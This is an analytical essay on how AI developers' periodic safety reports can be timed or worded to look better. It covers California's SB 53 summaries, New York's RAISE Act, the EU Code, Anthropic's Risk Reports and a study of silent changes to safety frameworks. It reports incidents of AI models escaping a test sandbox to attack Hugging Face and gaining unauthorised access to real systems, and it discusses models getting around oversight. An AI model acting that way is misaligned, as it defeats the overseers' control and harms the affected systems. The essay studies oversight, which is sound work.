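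Citations also cover only what an inspector notices during a visit, so the injury result matters. Mines report injuries themselves, so the researchers counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. These are hard to hide, and hiding them can lead to prison. The rule also gave companies little new reason to hide non-fatal injuries, because their financial reports did not have to list them.

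The mine study is therefore strong evidence for publishing inspectors' findings, but much weaker evidence for publishing figures that companies compile themselves. A mine owner facing embarrassing citations has few cheaper options than making the mine safer, whereas an employer with an embarrassing injury rate can look for a clinic that will help keep injuries off the record. None of these studies measured whether publishing a self-compiled rate increases under-recording, but bonuses, contracts and insurance premiums already seem to encourage it, and publication would add to the incentive. The same concern applies to AI incident counts that developers compile from their own records.

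GAO wanted inspectors to interview workers in every audit, and much sooner after the injuries, because workers were the only source of information besides the employer. OSHA agreed to both changes.

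## California's quarterly summaries and the reporting laws of New York and the EU

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, companies assess their own dangers and write their own reports, as they do with the American injury log. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models.

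An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, added an exception for good-faith statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found a similar pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

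### The schedule and the missing coverage date

The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule". Kodama and Chen describe this as a schedule arranged with the office, but the text the California Legislature passed only requires the developer to tell the office in writing. The act gives the office no power to refuse the schedule and doesn't define "reasonable". The Attorney General could still argue in court that a schedule was too slow. That argument would probably succeed against a two-year gap but not against a six-month gap, which is the longest interval in Anthropic's policy.

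The act doesn't set a coverage date either. A summary sent on 31 March could describe the company as it was that day or on 1 January, and the developer doesn't have to state which.

Suppose a developer files a summary on the last day of each quarter. It starts using a new model heavily on 15 January but doesn't finish assessing the risks until 2 April. The March summary can leave the assessment out, so the office may first learn of it on 30 June, 166 days after the heavy use began. If the developer had chosen to file only at the end of March and September, the wait would be 258 days.

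Two other parts of the act narrow this gap. A developer's safety framework has to cover how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and the developer has to follow its framework. If the framework requires a review before extensive use, the assessment should exist by 15 January and belongs in the March summary. If the developer releases the model in April, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the release date. The gap is widest for models that stay inside the company, especially if the company calls the first few months of use limited testing, which it might be able to do because the act doesn't define "extensively".

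### Whether the developer has to assess anything

"Any assessment" most naturally means whatever assessments the developer has made. On that reading, the clause doesn't require the developer to make any, and a developer that made none between April and June would have nothing to summarise at the end of June.

The framework also has to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, though, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A developer that never assessed this risk would almost certainly be breaking its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how often to assess. It could promise an assessment before each major internal launch and then go several quarters without such a launch, leaving it with nothing to send.

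A developer might also make the weak argument that an assessment doesn't count because it found little risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer could claim that if staff concluded the risk was not material, they did not assess a catastrophic risk. But elsewhere the act describes the same summaries as covering the "potential for" catastrophic risk, which includes assessments with reassuring results.

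The act defines "deploy" but not "internal use", so it is unclear whether safety testing counts as internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An ordinary reader would probably consider testing a model a use of it, but a company could argue that its summaries don't have to cover test environments.

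### How much a summary has to contain

The act lists what a large developer's report must summarise when it releases a model: the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. It has no such list for internal use, so a developer could send ten pages, or a single paragraph stating that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable.

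The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to confidential summaries as well as public ones, so even a one-paragraph summary would have to be true, though not necessarily informative. A short summary may be misleading if it omits an alarming finding, but probably not if it omits the method, date and amount of testing. The office might be able to ask for more through the form it designs for submissions, but the act does not give it a general power to set the contents by regulation or to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

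The act also does not require the developer to keep that assessment. Developers must keep unredacted information for five years only when they redact something from a document they publish. Charnock and colleagues hoped that regular reports would leave a written record for regulators to use later, but in California that record might consist of only the summary.

### Who reads it

The Office of Emergency Services has to review the incident reports that developers send, but the act doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries. It requires the office to limit access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

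The act also allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the governor, legislators and federal agencies, but again omits the summaries. A court might not treat this omission as a ban on sharing them, but a cautious official could. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly reports on incidents and on employees' disclosures. The act does not provide for a similar report on the summaries, so the state need not tell the public how many developers filed or what schedules they chose.

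Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model got past its monitors could help someone else do the same. But that reason doesn't apply to the schedules and filing dates, which an outsider would need to notice that a company had moved its reporting date.

The secrecy also makes compliance in 2026 very hard to judge. A developer on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by October. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide for company lawyers, notes that the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was providing contact details in the meantime.

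### Penalties and whistleblowers

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for missing a summary or making a misleading statement, the same maximum as for violating its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. If each missed summary counts as one violation, a developer that skipped a year's summaries would owe at most $4 million. That is 0.8% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, and much less for the biggest.

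The good-faith exception protects only statements that were both honest and reasonable. The act has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be fined.

The act also requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. This is a weak check on timing, because a developer that makes no changes after its review doesn't have to publish anything.

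Whistleblowers are probably the better protection. As with injury logs, workers may be the only source of information besides the company. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and show their directors what comes through it at least once a quarter.

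These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Kodama and Chen note that an older law protects all California employees who report a violation of any statute. That still leaves a gap for employees who report lawful window dressing. An engineer who notices that the company extends its monitoring every March and cuts it back every April may not have reasonable cause to believe that anyone has broken the law. The engineer would have a stronger case with a copy of a summary that presented the March figure as normal, but few engineers are likely to see one. Contractors have less protection, because the amendments removed them from the bill's whistleblower rules.

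### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a model release, not a quarterly summary. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident" that it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

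OpenAI's defence depends on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internally deployed model rated High for cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

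Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI concedes in its note that the critics' reading was natural. The company also clarified the rule at an awkward moment, in the same document that reported on the first model to trigger it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model's autonomy was uncertain. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied instead on its experts' judgment and substitutes such as a public benchmark of computer tasks. The system card contains evidence on both sides. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the problems in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

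OpenAI was fairly candid in the card about the safeguards themselves. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the framework did require such safeguards, OpenAI came close to admitting that they were missing.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a rule that OpenAI wrote and could reinterpret, but it does not show that OpenAI manipulated a reporting date. Outsiders could take part in the dispute only because OpenAI had published the rating, the note and the description of its monitoring. The Midas Project would not have seen these facts if they had appeared only in a quarterly summary.

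### Later allegations and the state's lawsuit

After the Hugging Face attack, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for internal deployment, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes a simpler allegation, which the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each a tier from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

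OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says this framework does not assess loss of control. This allegation seems harder to answer than the February one, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and the outcome would then depend on exactly what the framework promised.

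In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on SB 53. The state says in the complaint that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Still, if the Attorney General is right, the quarterly summaries either did not contain the missing information or did not reach the state's lawyers.

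### Proposals to check the reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the act took effect that transparency alone would not be enough. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

The most detailed study of how to put the act into practice is *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The title describes the approach they see in SB 53: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government,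 and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also regard the required level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the important early choices. (Since finishing their work on the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.)

The act doesn't make anyone responsible for verifying the internal-use summaries, so the state has to trust them, and "trust but verify" somewhat overstates the oversight they receive.

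That may change, because Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In September, he asked experts for proposals that included independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

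The experts reported in November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they recommended that the state license auditors, consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire them, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They also want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Adding this number to the reports would give developers a reason to care about the day or period over which they measured it. None of these recommendations is law yet, and legislators cannot propose new bills until they return on 7 December.

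### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act copies the California clause almost word for word, including "any assessment" and the undefined "summary", so it could be gamed in some of the same ways. But it gives the state more control, because a developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The New York State Senate's text also lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The office can make its own rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably require a coverage date or a minimum level of detail without new legislation. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On the same assumption as before, a developer that skipped four summaries could owe $10 million,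 compared with $4 million in California.

Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. Under the act, the statement need only list names, addresses, major owners and contact details, not safety information.

The New York law is weaker in two respects. It contains no whistleblower protections of its own, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model that a company uses only at its California offices could fall outside the law, although a developer with staff in New York would find it hard to restrict a model that way.

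Companies covered by both laws will presumably send both states the same document where they can. If a company chooses a different date for each state, New York's power to share its summaries could let officials compare the two documents, which would make it riskier for the company to prepare for one date at a time.

### The EU's six-monthly updates

The EU's Code of Practice relies less on fixed dates. As published in July 2025, it requires signatories to update their report on a model when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. They must also send the European AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

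Companies can skip the six-monthly update in some cases, such as when the model has not changed or when they expect to put a more capable one on the market in less than a month. The second exception depends on the company's own forecast, so if the launch slips, the old report stays in use for longer. The six-monthly rule also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which are the main reason for the American summaries.

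| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the regular report | risk from internal use | risk from internal use | most capable models on the market |
| Normal interval | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Route to a different interval | developer informs the office | developer needs the office's agreement | exceptions written into the Code |
| Status in December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | signatories expected to comply since August 2025 |

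The Code limits a company's choice of measurements more than either state's law does. According to Kodama and Chen, it says evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, and it recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Signatories must also use independent evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. These provisions make it harder to get a reassuring result by testing too little.

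The European Commission was due to begin enforcing these standards in August 2026. Companies that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

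## Anthropic's Risk Reports and their coverage date

California keeps developers' quarterly summaries secret and sets no coverage date for them. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule and gives them a coverage date, so outsiders can see how such a report works in practice.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets the rules for Risk Reports. A Risk Report must describe the covered models' dangerous abilities, the safeguards in place on the coverage date and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report assesses the company's models together.

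### The reports so far

Anthropic published its first two Risk Reports in February and August 2026. It had earlier published two narrower reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. The pilot, by Anthropic (2025), relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, an early form of coverage date. The other covered a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, has reviewed all or part of each report.

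| Report | Coverage date | Published | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | evidence mostly to 20 August 2025 | 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage report (Claude Opus 4.6) | none required | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| First Risk Report | none required | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 (automated research) |
| Second Risk Report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 20 October (misalignment) and 5 November 2026 (automated research) |

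### The missed deadline in 2024

The six-month limit goes back to evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. The old three-month limit applied to internal testing, not to a public report. The revised policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

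Anthropic said in its changelog that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This is a good reason, because rushed tests can produce reports that are on time but understate the danger. Anthropic said its teams had used the three extra days to elicit more of the model's capabilities. The compute trigger also meant that a large increase in training compute would still prompt an early assessment.

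But a three-day delay justifies a grace period of a week or two, not a doubled interval. Anthropic could also have kept a short test every three months and added a thorough one every six. The same revision dropped some fixed rules about testing effort, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to match the effort a real attacker might make, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. Anthropic gave itself more time in order to test better, but it also removed one of the few numbers an outsider could have used to check that it did.

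On balance, the case for some extra time is convincing, but the explanation doesn't show why it had to be three months.

### How much choice the interval leaves

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so it cannot put one off indefinitely after a bad period. It can still choose a favorable time within that range.

Anthropic can also choose the coverage date, which can be any day up to 30 days before publication. After the report of 14 August 2026, the next one is due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027, so its coverage date could fall anywhere from 15 October to 14 February, a range of about four months. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce the date in advance, so Anthropic could look back over the past month and pick the most flattering day.

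The August report came out exactly 30 days after its coverage date, the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic had introduced the coverage date only a week before the day it then used. Its stated reason was much the same as in 2024: it wanted thorough reports without having to add very recent changes "on short notice". (The policy's introduction still promises information on the models "at the time of publication", apparently left over from the earlier rule.)

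The coverage date looks more like a practical cut-off than an attempt to hide something. A 186-page report needs a cut-off, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new coverage date among the changes to the policy since the previous report. Stating the date also keeps readers from mistaking a description of 15 July for one of the whole half-year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while".

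The cut-off mattered in August because two incident disclosures fell between the coverage date and publication. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The policy allows a report to include later information but doesn't guarantee that this information will be complete.

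Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). This is only mild evidence of good faith, because the incidents were already public and leaving them out would have looked strange.

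### Which internal models count

A Risk Report must cover every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

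Under Anthropic's rule, a report covers any model that was in use on the coverage date and that the company judges risky by the day of publication. The timing of that judgment closes a gap that California leaves open, where a late assessment can keep a model out of a summary. A company could still delay its judgment until after publication, but with a coverage date 30 days earlier, the delay would have to last at least a month.

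Most of the remaining discretion comes from the word "significantly", which the policy doesn't define. "Large-scale" and "fully autonomous" are also open to interpretation. For example, a company could keep a human nominally in charge of work that a model does almost entirely alone.

The August report disclosed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic used it heavily for its own work. In a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, thezvi reports. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so reports tied to releases rather than to the calendar might never have disclosed it.

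Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. A company trying to make its date look good would probably not have volunteered this.

### Analyses between reports

Six months would be a long time to go without an update, so Anthropic also promises "off-cycle" analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

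This rule limits the benefit of choosing a convenient coverage date. If Anthropic set the date just before introducing a much more dangerous internal model, it would still have to publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the danger. But the 30 days start when the company recognises the danger, not when it starts using the model.

Suppose a model went into heavy internal use on 16 July, the day after the last coverage date. If Anthropic never judged the increase in risk significant enough for a separate analysis, the public might first read about the model on 14 February 2027, 213 days later. If Anthropic stopped using the model before the next coverage date, the wording seems to let the report leave it out.

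The comparison is also stricter for an off-cycle analysis. A Risk Report compares an internal model with those in earlier Risk Reports, while an off-cycle analysis compares it with every model analysed in any public document, including system cards. This difference probably mattered for Model 2, which was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, but not far ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that Model 2 belonged in the August report but didn't need an earlier analysis of its own.

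Anthropic changed the off-cycle rule in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The rule decides whether the public hears about a model within weeks or has to wait for the next report. In its public log, Anthropic gives only the thin explanation that the change "refines our approach", so readers have to work out whether the duty became stricter or looser from the marked-up text that the company published alongside it.

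Two days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model covers biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misalignment, and concludes that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model. Given that conclusion, the current rule would not have required an off-cycle analysis, but Anthropic assessed the model's risks in the system card anyway. System cards may often fill the gap for public models, but they can't for a model the company never releases.

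### Lapses in safeguards

The policy's most effective clause against window dressing covers safeguards that Anthropic has already described. The company must keep its practice in line with the description or report "noteworthy" deviations, explicitly including temporary ones, generally in the next Risk Report.

The developer in the earlier example monitored 60% of its internal AI activity for most of the quarter and 99% around the reporting date. Under Anthropic's rule, if it reported 99% and then dropped back to 60%, it would have to disclose the drop in its next report. Even if it raised coverage again just before that report, it would still have to account for the months in between, so readers would receive more than a snapshot.

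The protection depends on how precise the first description was. A developer that had written "we monitor most internal activity" could let its coverage fall to 60% without deviating from that description. The developer also decides which lapses are noteworthy, and an admission six months later doesn't help anyone who already relied on the original figure.

In August, Anthropic admitted that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, without its bioweapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because it had not noticed the gap earlier, Anthropic also made its February assessment of this type of risk less favourable, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. This is similar to a company restating its past accounts.

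The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of periodic Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading about such mistakes, some of which he found alarming. He made this conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't easily check. But a company that wanted only to look good would have had little reason to revise its February verdict.

More basically, a company can report only what it has noticed. After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. The fourth had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's first search had covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed the set containing this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found no other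 cases as serious.

Anthropic first described the January incident in September, after its second Risk Report, although the incident happened before the first. There is no sign that the company held it back, but someone reading only the reports could not distinguish an incident that nobody had found from one that the company had chosen to disclose later.

### When outsiders have to review a report

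Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions for themselves. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic decides whether this has happened. Its chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is heavily redacted. Since April 2026 the Trust, a group of trustees that helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review of any report. thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report and thought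 it should next time.

In a compulsory review, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, must receive nearly the whole report, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They would be well placed to notice a carefully chosen date or a missing model, though the policy includes no specific instruction to check for either and gives them no right to see daily records.

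The terms of METR's reviews have varied so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered.

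METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated review of the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such disagreements also matter for the review rule, because Anthropic's own judgment about automated research helps determine whether it has to allow a review.

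These reviews also arrived late. The November review appeared 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. When METR reviewed the February report in May, neither the report nor the review covered Mythos Preview, a newer and much more capable model. Under the formal process, Anthropic would ask reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a November report in the Financial Times that Anthropic has activated part of its policy. If that means a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, the compulsory rule will require an outside review of the next heavily redacted Risk Report.

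Two other checks don't depend on METR. Anthropic has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, some of whom will know whether the day it describes was typical. It also has to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, which should catch a late report but is not meant to judge whether the report is accurate.

### Other developers

No other large developer appears to publish a comparable report on a regular schedule. Other developers' scheduled reports mostly go confidentially to governments, under the Californian law and the EU Code. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, said they were published "with each major launch" (quoted by thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). When Anthropic introduced its new system, GovAI hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports, although it noted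 that the reports still relied largely on self-reporting.

The nearest public equivalent is an outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot, and METR used the same window for all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. To look better than usual, a company would have had to keep up the effort for a month instead of a day, and it could not have chosen a different month from its competitors.

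## Changes to safety frameworks between reports

A periodic report usually measures a company against its own safety framework. If the company loosens the framework between two reports, it can write "we met our criteria" in both, even if it would not have met the original criteria in the second.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows how this could happen. In August 2025 it set a limit for releasing a model, which had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, but outsiders could at least compare two numbers. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable. A model with the same score could now meet xAI's criteria,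 and xAI published no explanation of the change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. The paper warned that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no change log. It also noted that looser wording doesn't prove looser practice, because a company can simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules.

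### How Zhu traced the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this change companies disclose. It covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where leading companies promised to maintain such documents. Zhu collected 43 framework files and each company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

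Only seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version of their safety framework. Zhu tracked individual commitments through 12 of these developers' 19 revisions and found 710, of which 173 were new. A commitment here is any statement of what the company will do, aims to do, may do or already does.

A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what must happen in response to a result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a commitment without making it stronger or weaker is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example".

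For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction:

| Change | Company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Changelog quotes both phrases | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve | Changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
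| OpenAI reduced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access to an optional clause on outside evaluation | No mention in a twelve-item changelog | Silent |

### The silent revision rate

Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the company partially announced and *S* the number it left silent. The rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*
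- lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Suppose a company revises a framework that has 20 commitments. It leaves 12 unchanged, weakens six, strengthens two and adds two, so *M* is 10. Its changelog accurately describes four of these changes. The changelog also includes the line "we updated our testing schedule", which covers three weakened commitments without revealing that tests will be less frequent. It omits the other three changes.

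The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Both rates exclude the 12 unchanged commitments.

### Two-thirds of changes were hard to find

The actual figures were close to these. The eight traced revisions that came with an account from the company contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% (252 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118). The difference is 134 changes, about a third of the total, for which the company named the general topic but not the specific change.

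| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
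| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. This flatters the overall result. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's 358-word list for version 3.1 had a rate of 48%. Companies that listed more separate items tended to do better, but eight revisions are too few to measure this well. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements (61% against 70%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

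Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. This is a share of changes, not a measure of how much weaker the frameworks became overall. It also excludes the 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that most changes of all kinds were for the worse. Counting every new commitment as strengthening a framework would lower the share to 48%, but that is too generous because some are minor or replace stronger commitments.

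A company can also have good reasons to weaken a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a looser rule could make the company's risk reports more honest, but it also removes the consequence that made the reports matter.

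### What redlines show

A redline is a copy of the new document with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, since a reader can see every change. As a check, Zhu traced one such revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. With only the changelog and version history, two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict standard.

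One of those two altered which earlier models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether its periodic Risk Reports must cover that model. Someone who compared two Risk Reports without noticing this could mistake the effect of the rule change for a difference in the company's models.

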